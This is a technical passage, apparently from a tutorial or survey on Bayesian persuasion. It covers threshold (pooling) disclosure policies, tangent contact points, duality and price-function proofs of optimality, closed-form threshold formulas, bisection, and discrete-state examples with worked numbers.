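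With the payoff curve from the worked example, c(1) = ¼, so the sender reveals nothing whenever the prior mean is ¼ or less, whatever the shape of the prior. For example, if the state has density 4(1 − ω)³, low quality is common and the mean is 0.2. The receiver then accepts with probability 0.39 under no disclosure and 0.31 under full disclosure. Even when the sender adds the very best states to the pool, its mean is still in a region with many outside options, and those states are too rare to be worth showing separately.

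Full disclosure is a much more special case, since it requires V to be convex over the whole scale. If V is concave at the bottom, some pooling always helps, but the best pool can be small. If V is concave only near zero, the contact point may reach the bottom of the scale while t is still low. The pool mean is positive at that t, so the contact point and the pool mean must have met at an even lower threshold.

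### Where the name comes from

Feng and colleagues call c(t) the "tangent contact point". Their response curve turns from concave to convex at zero, where the receiver is indifferent, and their scale is unbounded in both directions, so every positive threshold has a contact point. They prove that as the threshold rises, the contact point falls steadily from zero without limit, and that it is always closer to zero than the threshold is.

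In the limiting case of a perfectly rational receiver with a known standard, the response curve is a step. In the defect-rate example from the first section, he accepts if the expected defect rate is at most 0.3. The line drawn left from any threshold t above 0.3 touches the corner of the step, so the contact point stays at 0.3 as t changes. The sender raises t until the pool mean reaches 0.3. With a uniform prior, this happens at t = 0.6, the threshold found earlier. If the prior mean is 0.3 or less, she pools all states.

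The contact point is different from the "contact set", a term that *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (2022) takes from optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost. The term is part of an approach called duality, which assigns a price to each state. In *Persuasion and Matching* (2023), the prices must be high enough that the sender's payoff from inducing any belief never exceeds the average price of the states under that belief. At the optimal prices, she uses only messages for which her payoff equals that average price. *The Persuasion Duality* (2019) compares this to a firm that does not operate a process if it costs more than it earns.

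The contact set consists of the pairs of an action and a state whose constraint holds with equality. Suppose the receiver's action equals his posterior mean and the sender's payoff from it is the V of the worked example. With a uniform prior, every state up to ¾ is paired in the contact set with the action 3/8, and each higher state is paired with the action equal to it.

A contact point is a single number, and even a poorly chosen threshold can have one. The contact point depends only on the payoff curve, whereas the contact set depends on the optimal prices and therefore also on the prior.

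## How can one prove that no other policy does better?

The first-order condition only compares thresholds with one another. A sender could also pool the middle of the scale, use several pools or send messages at random, and there are too many such policies to check one by one. One can instead prove optimality by finding an upper bound on every policy's payoff and showing that the threshold policy reaches it. The bound comes from replacing the payoff curve with a higher, convex curve, for which the best policy is obvious.

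### The bounding function

Suppose V is inverse S-shaped with inflection point x, and let t be the best threshold, strictly inside the scale, with pool mean μ. The bounding function B follows the tangent at μ over the pool and the payoff curve above it:

B(m) = V(μ) + V′(μ)(m − μ) for m ≤ t, and B(m) = V(m) for m > t.

The two pieces join at t because the tangent at the pool mean meets the curve there. Kolotilin and colleagues build the mirror image of this function for top pooling. The proof uses two facts about the function.

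B is nowhere below V. Above t, the two are equal. Up to x, V is concave, so its tangent lies on or above it. Between x and t, V is convex. The tangent is at or above V at x and meets it at t, and a convex curve never rises above a straight line between two points where the line is at or above it.

B is also convex. It is linear up to t and follows a convex stretch of V after that, so convexity could fail only at t. But V approaches the line from below as m rises to t, so at t it must be at least as steep as the line. The slope of B therefore cannot fall at t.

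### The chain of inequalities

Now take any policy at all, and let H be the distribution of posterior means it produces. Then

∫ V dH ≤ ∫ B dH ≤ ∫ B dF = F(t) · V(μ) + ∫ₜ¹ V(x) f(x) dx.

The left-hand side is the sender's payoff under that policy. The first inequality holds because B is never below V. The second holds because B is convex and H is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior F, which cannot raise the average of a convex function. The final equality holds because B is a straight line over the pool, so its average there is its value at the pool mean, V(μ), and because B equals V above the pool. The right-hand side is W(t), the payoff from pooling below t, so no policy does better than pooling below t.

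Kolotilin and colleagues explain the argument with an imaginary third party whose payoff curve is B. Her curve is convex, so she does best under full disclosure, which gives her exactly what the threshold policy gives the sender. The sender's curve is never above hers, so no policy can give the sender more than that.

The proof uses the S-shape only to establish the two facts about B, so it works for any curve that meets the two conditions given earlier for a single prior. Those conditions are therefore sufficient.

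A threshold can satisfy the first-order condition and still fail this test. In the earlier example with V″(m) = (m − 0.1)(m − 0.5), the false solution at about 0.15 fails because its pool mean is about 0.076, where V is convex. The tangent there lies below the curve, so it isn't an upper bound on V.

Under the conditions given earlier, the same proof works for full disclosure, where B is V itself, and for no disclosure, where B is the tangent to V at the prior mean.

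### The check with numbers

In the worked example, quality is uniform, V(m) = ½ + 4(m − ½)³, and the tangent at the pool mean, 3/8, meets the curve again at the threshold, ¾. The distance from the curve up to the tangent is

4(m − 3/8)²(¾ − m),

which is never negative on the pool and is zero only at 3/8 and ¾. At ¾, the slope of B jumps from 0.1875 to 0.75, so B is convex.

In the average of B under the prior, the pool contributes ¾ × 0.4922 = 0.3691 and the states above it contribute 0.1836. The sum, 0.5527, equals the threshold policy's acceptance probability (0.553 when rounded).

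Any other policy gives the sender a lower payoff because it makes at least one of the two inequalities strict. The first is strict if the policy produces posterior means where V is below B, and the second is strict if the policy pools states across a range where B is not straight.

| Policy | Acceptance | Loss at first inequality | Loss at second inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool below 0.75 | 0.553 | 0 | 0 |
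| Pool below 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Pool below 0.9 | 0.536 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Reveal everything | 0.500 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Reveal nothing | 0.500 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Reveal below 0.25, pool the rest | 0.447 | 0.068 | 0.037 |

If the pool is too small, only the first inequality is strict, because all the pooled states lie where B is straight. If the pool is too large, the second inequality is strict as well, because the pool includes states above ¾ that the sender should have revealed.

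### A bound from every tangent

The same construction gives an upper bound even if t is not the best threshold. For any t between ½ and 1, we can draw the tangent line back to the contact point c(t) and follow the payoff curve above t. The resulting function is convex and never below V, so no policy can achieve more than the function's average under the prior.

| Threshold | Acceptance if the sender pools below it | Upper bound from its tangent |
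|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.531 | 0.563 |
| 0.60 | 0.543 | 0.559 |
| 0.75 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| 0.90 | 0.536 | 0.573 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.625 |

The payoff equals the bound only at ¾, where the contact point equals the pool mean. A sender who has chosen 0.6 can still tell from that row alone that no other policy would raise acceptance by more than 0.016.

The lowest such bound comes from minimizing the average under the prior over all convex functions on or above V. This minimization is the dual of the sender's maximization problem, and the average of any candidate function is an upper bound on the value the sender can achieve.

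### The linear program behind the method

Kolotilin derives the dual by writing the sender's problem as a linear program, in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of a state ω and a posterior mean m. The probability of each state, summed over all messages, must equal its prior probability, and the states behind a message with posterior mean m must average m.

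The dual attaches a multiplier to each constraint, η(ω) for each state and ν(m) for each message. It minimizes the prior average of η subject to

η(ω) + ν(m)(ω − m) ≥ V(m) for every state ω and every posterior mean m.

Averaging the inequality over the combinations that a policy produces shows why any such multipliers limit the sender's payoff. The term with ν vanishes because the states behind each message average m, so the sender's payoff is at most the prior average of η. The two are equal only if the inequality holds with equality at essentially every combination the policy uses. This requirement is called complementary slackness, and a policy that meets it is optimal.

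For bottom pooling, the multipliers come straight from the bounding function. Set η = B, and let ν(m) be minus the slope of B at m. Since B is convex, it lies above its own tangents, so B(ω) ≥ B(m) + B′(m)(ω − m). Since B(m) ≥ V(m), the constraint follows. (At the join, where B has a kink, the slope on either side will do.)

Kolotilin also proves the converse, that every optimal policy has multipliers that satisfy complementary slackness. This is why his conditions for interval disclosure are necessary as well as sufficient. If bottom pooling at t is optimal, η must equal V at every revealed state and be a straight line over the pool, so B is the only candidate for η. If B fails the test, bottom pooling at t is not optimal.

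*Persuasion and Matching* points out that the 2018 article's argument for this converse was incomplete at one step, the claim that ν can always be bounded. It proves the duality result in a different way. The gap does not affect the use of B to show that a policy is optimal, because the chain of inequalities does not rely on an existence theorem.

### What the prices mean

Economists interpret the multiplier η(ω) as a price for state ω, which is why the bounding function is also called a price function. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019) describes an economy in which the sender is a consumer. She buys posterior beliefs at market prices and pays with her endowment, the prior. A single firm can garble the state, making information about it less precise. Standard theorems about markets then give a way to verify that a policy is optimal.

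When the receiver accepts at an expected quality of 0.7 and quality is uniform, the sender pools everything above 0.4. The price function is zero up to 0.4 and then rises in a straight line, passing through 1 at quality 0.7 and reaching 2 at quality 1. A product of quality 1 is worth two acceptances because the sender can pool it with an equally likely product of quality 0.4, and the receiver accepts both since their average is 0.7. The average price under the prior is 0.6, which is the highest possible probability of acceptance. V is a step function here and has no tangent at 0.7, but the proof needs only a convex function that is never below V and whose average under the prior equals the policy's probability of acceptance.

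*The Persuasion Duality* explains why the prices must be convex. It treats the sender as a producer who owns the states as raw materials, and adds a wholesaler who wants to buy them all as cheaply as possible. For the producer, a mixture of states with average m is as good as the same quantity of state m. If the wholesaler paid more for state m than for the mixture, the producer could sell the mixture as state m and collect the higher price. The wholesaler gains nothing by offering prices that allow this.

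If the prior shifts slightly from one state to another, the sender's best payoff changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two states' optimal prices. If this rate is infinite, as the slope of √x is at zero, no finite prices can support the optimum. *The Persuasion Duality* proves that optimal prices fail to exist only in this case, which cannot occur if the sender's payoff changes at a bounded rate as beliefs change.

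Strong duality means that both problems have solutions and that their values are equal. Dizdar and Kovac (2020), in *A simple proof of strong duality in the linear persuasion problem*, prove it for payoffs that depend only on the posterior mean, under slightly weaker assumptions than Dworczak and Martini do. They first show directly that optimal prices exist, then exchange the roles of the two problems to show that their values are equal.

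When the payoff curve V is smooth, strong duality makes guessing a reliable method. *The Persuasion Duality* starts by guessing the posterior means that the best policy produces. It draws the tangent to V at each of these means and sets the price at every point to the height of the highest tangent there. A policy that produces these means is optimal exactly when the price function is nowhere below V and each state's price lies on the tangent at the mean of every message sent in that state. In the worked example, the guess is 3/8 and every mean from ¾ to 1, and the highest tangents form B.

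### Why not work with beliefs directly?

Kamenica and Gentzkow's original method is to plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and find the lowest concave function on or above that graph. The function's value at the prior is the sender's best payoff. With two states, a belief is a single number, so one can draw the function by hand. With a continuum of states, a belief is a probability distribution, and the graph has infinitely many dimensions. The result still holds, but it offers little help in finding the best policy.

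Applying the method to V(m) instead gives only an upper bound, as in the three-state example in the first section. In the worked example, the lowest concave function above V equals 0.625 at the prior mean of ½. The sender can't achieve this value, because that would require a posterior mean of 1 with probability 1/3, and state 1 has probability zero.

The last bound in the table of tangents, where the bounding function is a single straight line, is also 0.625. A straight line has the same average under all distributions with the same mean, so this bound relies only on the fact that posterior means must average to the prior mean. A bound built from a convex function also relies on the fact that posterior means cannot be more spread out than the prior, which lowers the bound from 0.625 to 0.553.

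### The contact set

The contact set, introduced in the previous section, records where complementary slackness allows a policy to operate. When the receiver's action a equals his posterior mean, the constraint that defines the set in *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* is

p(ω) ≥ V(a) + q(a)(ω − a),

where p is the price function and q is ν with its sign reversed. At any action that an optimal policy uses, q(a) = V′(a). The right-hand side is then the value of assigning state ω to action a. It includes the payoff V(a) from the action itself and the effect of the state on the posterior mean of that message.

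In the worked example, state 0 is worth 0.422 in the pool and 0 if revealed. State 0.5 is worth 0.516 in the pool and 0.5 if revealed, while state 0.9 is worth 0.591 in the pool and 0.756 if revealed. The two values are equal, at 0.5625, for the threshold state ¾, so the contact set switches there from the pool's action, 3/8, to the action equal to the state. The contact set pairs the threshold state with both actions, but this does not matter because that state has probability zero.

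A feasible policy is optimal if and only if it uses only pairs in the contact set. An optimal policy can therefore use more than one message for the pooled states. With a uniform prior, for example, the sender could give each pair of states ω and ¾ − ω its own message. Each of these messages has mean 3/8, so the receiver acts as before. *Persuasion and Matching* proves that, under its assumptions, the sender can always replicate a policy's results with messages that pool at most two states each.

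### When the optimum is unique

Since different messages can lead to the same actions, uniqueness here means that every optimal policy produces the same distribution of posterior means. Kolotilin and colleagues give a sufficient condition. For bottom pooling, it requires that

1. the tangent at μ lies strictly above V at every other point below t, and
2. V is strictly convex from t to 1.

Any other optimal policy must also satisfy both inequalities in the chain with equality. Equality in the second requires the policy to reveal the states above t, because pooling any of them would lower the average of a strictly convex function. The remaining states must then produce posterior means below t. Equality in the first allows only posterior means where B and V touch, and the only such point below t is μ. The worked example meets both requirements, so its threshold policy is unique in this sense.

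By contrast, the sender in the first section who faced both easy and choosy buyers has many optimal policies. Her payoff curve is flat at ½ from 0.2 to 0.5 and then rises in a straight line. The bounding function is ½ up to 0.5 and follows the payoff curve from there, so the two coincide from 0.2 upwards. Pooling all states below any threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 gives her 0.625. A pass/fail report with its cutoff at 0.5 does equally well, because the choosy buyers' acceptance rate is a straight line above that point, so pooling the high states doesn't lower her payoff.

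## When can the threshold be written as a formula?

At an interior optimum, the pool mean μ(t) equals the contact point c(t). To write the threshold t as a formula, we need explicit expressions for μ(t) and c(t) that give an equation we can solve algebraically. The contact point depends only on the payoff curve and the pool mean only on the prior, so we can look for convenient curves and priors separately and then combine them.

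### Payoff curves with an explicit contact point

The threshold is easiest to write as a formula when the receiver accepts at a known level r, because the curve is then a step whose contact point is always r. Kolotilin notes that for top pooling, only one threshold gives the pool a mean of r.

A cubic comes next. Take V(m) = (m − x)³, which turns from concave to convex at x. Multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a straight line changes nothing here. The algebra from the earlier example with x = ½ works for any x and gives

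c(t) = x − (t − x)/2 = (3x − t)/2.

A negative multiple of the cubic is S-shaped and satisfies the same equation, so the formula also serves for top pooling.

If the concave stretch is a parabola, the contact point involves a square root. Suppose V(m) = A + Bm − dm² on that stretch, and let Δ(t) be the height of the actual curve at t above the continued parabola. A tangent to the parabola at c is d(t − c)² above the parabola at t. To meet the curve there, it needs d(t − c)² = Δ(t), so

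c(t) = t − √(Δ(t)/d).

For example, let the outside option have density 4|r − ½|, which falls in a straight line from 2 to 0 and rises back to 2. The payoff curve of a sender who cares only about acceptance is two parabolas joined at ½, with d = 2 and Δ(t) = 4(t − ½)². The contact point is t − √2(t − ½), about 0.41 times as far from ½ as the threshold. With a uniform state, the best threshold is √2/(2√2 − 1), or about 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the density 12(r − ½)².

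### Priors with a linear pool mean

The pool mean has an explicit formula for many priors, but the equation is easiest to solve when that mean is linear in t. If the state is uniform on [0, 1], the mean of the states below the threshold is t/2, and the mean of those above it is (1 + t)/2.

The threshold also has a formula under the prior F(ω) = ω^k when the low states are pooled. This prior makes high states more common than the uniform prior does if k is above 1, and low states more common if k is below 1. The distribution of states below t has the same shape as the full prior, scaled down to [0, t], so the pool mean is a fixed fraction of the threshold, kt/(k + 1).

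Two standard distributions without an upper limit also give a simple formula for the mean of the states above t. Under an exponential distribution with rate λ, the states above t are distributed like the original ones shifted up by t, so their mean is t + 1/λ. Under a Pareto distribution, the state exceeds ω with probability (ω₀/ω)^α, where ω₀ is the lowest possible state. The states above t also follow a Pareto distribution, with minimum t, so their mean is αt/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1.

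### The formulas

Write the pool mean as p + qt. With a cubic payoff, setting this equal to (3x − t)/2 gives

t = (3x − 2p)/(1 + 2q).

With an all-or-nothing payoff, setting it equal to r gives t = (r − p)/q. The table lists the results.

| Pool | Payoff | Prior | Best threshold | Contact point | Reveal nothing if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom | cubic, inflection x | uniform | 3x/2 | 3x/4 | x ≥ 2/3 |
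| bottom | cubic, inflection x | F = ω^k | 3x(k + 1)/(3k + 1) | 3xk/(3k + 1) | x ≥ (3k + 1)/(3k + 3) |
| bottom | accept if mean is at most r | uniform | 2r | r | r ≥ ½ |
| bottom | accept if mean is at most r | F = ω^k | r(k + 1)/k | r | r ≥ k/(k + 1) |
| top | reversed cubic, inflection x | uniform | (3x − 1)/2 | (3x + 1)/4 | x ≤ 1/3 |
| top | accept if mean is at least r | uniform | 2r − 1 | r | r ≤ ½ |
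| top | accept if mean is at least r | exponential | r − 1/λ | r | r ≤ 1/λ |
| top | accept if mean is at least r | Pareto | r(α − 1)/α | r | r ≤ αω₀/(α − 1) |

The last column covers cases where the formula would put the threshold at or beyond the top of the scale. For example, with a cubic payoff and a uniform state, the formula gives 3x/2, which exceeds 1 when x exceeds 2/3, and the sender then discloses nothing.

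The rows with ω^k show how the prior affects the threshold. With x = ½, the best threshold is 0.90 for k = ½, 0.75 for k = 1 and 0.64 for k = 2. When high states are more common, the pool's average lies closer to its upper end, so it meets the falling contact point at a lower threshold.

For the all-or-nothing payoffs, the formulas also show how much the sender gains from pooling. Suppose the receiver would reject without further information. With a uniform state, the best top pool doubles the probability of acceptance, from 1 − r under full disclosure to 2(1 − r). With an exponential state, the probability rises from e^(−λr) to e^(1−λr), a factor of e (about 2.72) whatever the acceptance level. With a Pareto state, the factor is (α/(α − 1))^α, which is 4 at α = 2 and falls towards e as α grows.

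### Small changes that complicate the formula

A prior can be convenient at one end of the scale and awkward at the other. The exponential distribution has the simple rule t = r − 1/λ for top pooling. For bottom pooling, the average state below t is

1/λ − t/(e^(λt) − 1),

because cutting the distribution off from above changes its shape. Setting this equal to r gives an equation with t both inside and outside an exponential, which has no solution in elementary functions. One can write the answer with the Lambert W function, but its values come from solving an equation of the same kind numerically. For λ = 1 and r = 0.5, the threshold is about 1.26.

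Other combinations still have a formula, though a longer one. Suppose the state has density 2(1 − ω), so low states are the most common. The average below t is t(3 − 2t)/(6 − 3t). With the cubic payoff, the threshold then solves a quadratic equation:

7t² − (12 + 9x)t + 18x = 0.

The smaller root is the threshold. At x = ½, the threshold is 6/7 and the pool mean is 9/28. Once x reaches 5/9, the sender reveals nothing.

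The earlier curve V, a polynomial of degree four with V″(m) = (m − 0.1)(m − 0.5), also leads to a quadratic equation when the state is uniform. The tangency condition reduces to 2.75t² − 2.4t + 0.3 = 0, which has roots (24 ± √246)/55. The larger root, about 0.72, is the best threshold.

### The logistic payoff and bisection

The logistic payoff of the error-prone receiver in Feng and colleagues' model does not lead to a formula. On a scale where he prefers low states, it is

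V(m) = 1/(1 + e^(β(m − x))).

He accepts with probability ½ at m = x, and β is his precision. Write P for the height of the curve at the contact point, V(c). The slope there is −βP(1 − P), so the contact point solves

V(t) = P − βP(1 − P)(t − c).

The unknown c appears both on its own and, through P, in an exponential, so no elementary formula isolates it. Feng and colleagues leave the tangency condition as an equation and give an algorithm that computes the best policy in polynomial time.

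For a continuous prior, a short search finds the threshold without computing the contact point. It starts from a trial threshold t and computes the mean μ of the states pooled below t. It then raises t if the tangent to the payoff curve at μ is above the curve at t, and lowers t if the tangent is below. If the curve is inverse S-shaped, the search cannot settle on a false peak, because of the single-peak result of Kolotilin and colleagues.

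Bisection starts with a lower and an upper value for the threshold. The lower value is the inflection point x, where enlarging the pool still helps. The upper value is the threshold at which the pool mean reaches x, where the pool is already too large. If the prior mean is below x, the upper value is instead the top of the scale, and the sender should first check whether revealing nothing is best. Bisection then tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the best threshold and repeats.

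Take x = 0.3, β = 20 and a uniform state. The search starts between 0.3 and 0.6.

| Threshold tried | Pool mean | Height of tangent at t | Height of curve at t | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4500 | 0.2250 | 0.146 | 0.047 | raise |
| 0.5250 | 0.2625 | −0.465 | 0.011 | lower |
| 0.4875 | 0.2438 | −0.147 | 0.023 | lower |
| 0.4688 | 0.2344 | 0.005 | 0.033 | lower |
| 0.4594 | 0.2297 | 0.077 | 0.040 | raise |
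| 0.4641 | 0.2320 | 0.041 | 0.036 | raise |
| 0.4664 | 0.2332 | 0.023 | 0.035 | lower |

After these seven steps, the threshold lies in an interval about 0.002 wide, and ten more steps would shrink the interval to about two millionths. The threshold is 0.465 to three decimals, with a pool mean of 0.232.

At this threshold, the receiver accepts with probability 0.371. Pooling all states below 0.6, which is best when the receiver never errs, would reduce that probability to 0.300. Full disclosure gives exactly the same probability as that pool, because the logistic curve and the pooled states are both symmetric around 0.3.

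One can also search over the contact point, as Curello and Sinander do in proving that an optimal price function exists. They pick a point on the concave stretch, draw the tangent there and find the states where the tangent lies above the curve. If the mean of these states equals the chosen point, the tangent is correct. The mean is above the chosen point at the lower end of the concave stretch and below it at the upper end, so by continuity the two are equal somewhere in between. This method also works for a curve that is convex on both sides of its concave stretch.

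### Explicit contact points in a model of advice

Jain and Roy's *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) derives both the cubic and the square-root formulas in a model of a firm. Headquarters must choose the capacity of a new product line. A regional manager privately knows local conditions, which are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Neither knows future demand. The manager's preferred capacity responds more strongly to demand than headquarters' does, so the gap between their preferred capacities, called the conflict, depends on demand. Headquarters commits to a public study of demand before the manager gives her advice.

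Here the state is the conflict, which is either L or H, with L below H. The posterior mean m is the expected conflict after the study's report. Headquarters is the sender because it chooses the study, and its payoff is a function of m plus a constant. The parameter γ measures how much headquarters' own best capacity depends on demand, relative to the conflict.

Suppose first that headquarters can also commit to how it will use the advice. Its best rule lets the manager choose any capacity up to a cap, which is tighter when the expected conflict is larger. For m up to ½, the payoff is

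−(1 − γ)m² + (4/3)m³.

This is a cubic with its inflection point at (1 − γ)/4. Headquarters may issue one report that certifies high conflict and another that pools low conflict with some of the high-conflict cases. H then plays the part of the threshold, and the contact point is

3(1 − γ)/8 − H/2,

which is (3x − t)/2 with x = (1 − γ)/4 and t = H. No formula for the pool mean is needed, because headquarters can choose how many high-conflict cases to pool.

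With γ = 0.1, L = 0.05 and H = 0.4, the contact point is 0.1375. If the prior mean is 0.25, the conflict is high with probability 4/7. Headquarters certifies three quarters of the high-conflict cases and pools the remaining quarter with all the low-conflict ones, so the pool mean is 0.1375. If the prior mean is 0.1375 or less, headquarters runs no study. If the contact point were at or below L, it would reveal everything.

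The formula fails when H exceeds ½. Above ½, headquarters ignores the manager, so the payoff no longer follows the same cubic. The contact point still solves a cubic equation, which Jain and Roy do not solve explicitly.

The square roots appear when headquarters cannot commit to how it will use the advice. The manager can then credibly distinguish only a limited number of cases, and fewer as the conflict grows. She has at most three usable messages when the expected conflict is between 1/24 and 1/12, and at most two when it is between 1/12 and 1/4. Above 1/4, no message conveys anything. With γ = 0, the payoff is a concave parabola in the expected conflict within each range that allows several messages, and it is constant above 1/4. It has an upward kink at each boundary between ranges.

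Suppose that γ = 0, L = 0 and H is just above 1/4. The payoff is −1/48 − m² with two messages and −1/12 with none, so Δ(H) = H² − 1/16 and the contact point is

H − √(H² − 1/16).

A second contact point lies at the low end. With no conflict, the manager reveals everything she knows, and a line from the payoff at zero touches the two-message parabola at 1/(4√3), about 0.144. At H = 0.27, the first contact point is 0.168. For this H, headquarters sometimes certifies the absence of conflict if the prior mean is below 0.144, runs no study if it is between 0.144 and 0.168, and sometimes certifies high conflict if it is above 0.168.

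As H rises, the upper contact point falls. It reaches 0.144 at H = 1/(2√3), about 0.289, where a single line touches the payoff curve at 0, at 0.144 and at H. For any larger H, full disclosure is best. Jain and Roy find a similar switch within each range of messages. For γ = 0 and L = 0, their formulas give the following policies:

| High level of conflict, H | Best study |
|---|---|
| 0.083 to 0.095 | certify no conflict, reveal nothing or certify high conflict, depending on the prior |
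| 0.095 to 0.144 | reveal everything |
| 0.144 to 0.250 | certify no conflict or reveal nothing, depending on the prior |
| 0.250 to 0.289 | certify no conflict, reveal nothing or certify high conflict, depending on the prior |
| above 0.289 | reveal everything |

So even with an explicit formula for every contact point, one still has to work out which formula applies.

If both levels of conflict are positive, one line may touch the parabolas for n and m messages, where n is larger than m and m is at least 2. With s = 1 + 3γ, the two contact points are

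(1/(2mn)) · √((m² − s)/(n² − s)) and (1/(2mn)) · √((n² − s)/(m² − s)).

In Jain and Roy's main example, γ = 0.1, L = 0.0249 and H = 0.26. The line touches the four-message parabola at 3/112 and the two-message parabola at 7/48. With a prior mean of 0.08, the best study leads to these two values with probabilities 0.553 and 0.447, and never to a conversation with three messages. L does not appear in either formula, but if it were lower by only 0.00002, the line would no longer lie above the whole payoff curve, and the proof that this study is best would fail.

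## What happens when there are only a few possible states?

With finitely many states, the threshold usually falls on a state with positive probability, so it matters whether the sender pools or reveals that state. The best policy often pools it only part of the time. In the model of advice, for example, headquarters certified three quarters of the high-conflict cases and pooled the rest. If the prior is continuous, the threshold state has probability zero, and the choice makes no difference.

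*Political Disagreement and Information in Elections* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gave sufficient conditions for threshold disclosure with discrete states. Kolotilin and colleagues showed in their 2019 draft that their theorem on the shape of the payoff curve also holds for discrete states if the sender can randomise at the threshold state.

### One number for each policy

With discrete states, a bottom-pooling policy has two parts. The threshold state is the highest state that the sender pools at least partly, and the fraction θ is the share of that state that she pools. If the states have probabilities λ₁, λ₂ and so on from the bottom, and the threshold state is number ℓ, the pooled mass is

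q = λ₁ + … + λ_{ℓ−1} + θλ_ℓ.

Feng and colleagues work with q alone, because it determines both the threshold state and θ. If we add up the states' probabilities from the lowest state upward, the threshold state is the one at which the total reaches q, and θ is the share of its probability needed to reach q exactly.

The sender can then choose a policy by choosing the pooled mass q, a single number between 0 and 1. The pair (ℓ, θ) is harder to work with because θ jumps from 1 to 0 when the threshold moves up to the next state, even though the policy hardly changes. The pool mean changes continuously with q. If the receiver is error-prone, the sender's payoff also changes continuously with q, rising to a single peak and then falling. The average of two pooled masses is also a pooled mass, whereas randomizing between two bottom-pooling policies with different thresholds does not give a bottom-pooling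 policy. Feng and colleagues rely on this when the sender does not know how rational the receiver is.

The slope of the payoff in q is the expression from the continuous case,

V(μ) + V′(μ)(v_ℓ − μ) − V(v_ℓ),

where μ is the pool mean and v_ℓ is the value of the threshold state. As the sender pools more of one state, v_ℓ stays fixed and only μ moves. When she starts on the next state, v_ℓ jumps. The slope can therefore switch from positive to negative between two states without ever being zero, and the best policy then splits no state.

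### Five states and a rational receiver

Feng and colleagues give an example with five states, whose values are −2, −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. A state's value is the receiver's gain from refusing instead of accepting, so low values favour acceptance. A fully rational receiver accepts if the expected value is at most zero. The prior mean is 0.75, so he refuses if he learns nothing. Under full disclosure, he accepts in the two lowest states, which have a total probability of 0.3.

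The sender can use those two states to win acceptance in others. Their values, weighted by probability, add up to −0.4. Pooling the third state adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which leaves −0.3. Pooling all of the fourth would add 0.45 and raise the pool mean above zero, so the sender pools only two thirds of it, which adds 0.3 and brings the mean to zero. The pooled mass is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7.

| Pooled mass | Value of threshold state | Fraction of it pooled | Pool mean | Probability of acceptance |
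|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1 | all | −1.33 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | all | −0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1/3 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | all | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 3 | all | 0.75 | 0 |

A bounding function confirms that no other policy does better. Up to value 1.5, it is the straight line that equals 1 at value 0 and 0 at value 1.5. Above 1.5, it stays at 0. This function is convex and never below the receiver's step-shaped response. It equals 7/3, 5/3, 2/3, 0 and 0 at the five states, and its average under the prior is 0.7.

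### The prosecutor as the two-state case

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor faces the same problem with two states. If guilt has the value −1 and innocence the value 1, the judge convicts when the expected value is at most zero. Guilt contributes −0.3 to the pool, so the pool can also include innocent defendants with a total probability of 0.3, which are the three sevenths of the innocent from the first section. Innocence is the threshold state, and the pool's total probability, 0.6, is the conviction rate.

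With only two states, the prosecutor can do no better than full disclosure unless he randomises, because the judge acquits everyone if he pools all the innocent with the guilty. Kolotilin and colleagues' draft has a similar example in which high states favour acceptance. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver accepts if the expected state is at least r, which is above ½. Under the best policy, the receiver accepts with probability 1/(2r), compared with ½ if the sender cannot randomise. For r = 0.7, these probabilities are 0.71 and 0.50.

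### Conditions for the best threshold

The calculation is less direct when the receiver makes errors, because there is no longer a fixed target for the pool mean. Feng and colleagues characterise the best policy by conditions on ℓ, θ and an auxiliary number z, whose contact point is the pool mean μ.

- **Tangency:** V(z) = V(μ) + V′(μ)(z − μ).
- **Threshold selection:** the threshold state is the highest state whose value is at most z.
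- **Threshold matching:** (1 − θ)(z − v_ℓ) = 0.
- **Bounds:** θ lies between 0 and 1, μ is at most zero and z is at least zero.

Tangency and the bounds on μ and z give the usual bounding function, whose two pieces join at z. Threshold selection ensures that the pooled states lie under the straight piece and the states above the threshold lie under the curved piece. The bounds on θ make it a valid probability.

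Threshold matching is needed because a split state appears in two messages. At v_ℓ, the pooled part is worth the height of the tangent, and the revealed part is worth the height of the curve. The sender splits the state only if these heights are equal, which requires z = v_ℓ. If she pools all of the threshold state, z can lie anywhere from that state up to, but not including, the next.

Both cases occur with the five states above. If the receiver's precision β is 5, then z = 1.5 and the contact point is about −0.432. The sender pools about 14.5 percent of the fourth state, which brings the pool's mean to that point and its mass to about 0.54. If β is 1, z is about 1.24, between the third and fourth states, and she pools exactly the three lowest states, with a mean of −0.6. The same pool is best for every positive β below about 2.4.

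For any finite positive β, the conditions have exactly one solution. To find it, Feng and colleagues take each state i with a value of at least zero, compute its contact point c_i, and ask what fraction of the state would bring the pool mean to c_i:

p_i = [λ₁(c_i − v₁) + … + λ_{i−1}(c_i − v_{i−1})] / [λ_i(v_i − c_i)].

If p_i is negative, the mean of the states below i is already above c_i, so the sender should leave state i out of the pool. The threshold state is the highest state with both a positive value and a nonnegative p_i, and θ is the smaller of p_i and 1. If no state qualifies, the sender pools only the states with values of zero or less.

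For a fully rational receiver, the contact point is zero when the prior mean is positive. The formula then gives 4 for the third state, 2/3 for the fourth and −1/4 for the fifth, so the fourth is the threshold state and θ = 2/3.

### When the sender cannot randomise

A promise to randomise is hard to check. If a regulator passes a weak bank, outsiders cannot tell whether a coin toss or a favour decided the result. *On Monotone Persuasion*, by Kolotilin and colleagues, therefore studies monotone policies, which never randomise and pool only neighbouring states. Such a policy cannot give a weaker bank a higher score than a stronger one.

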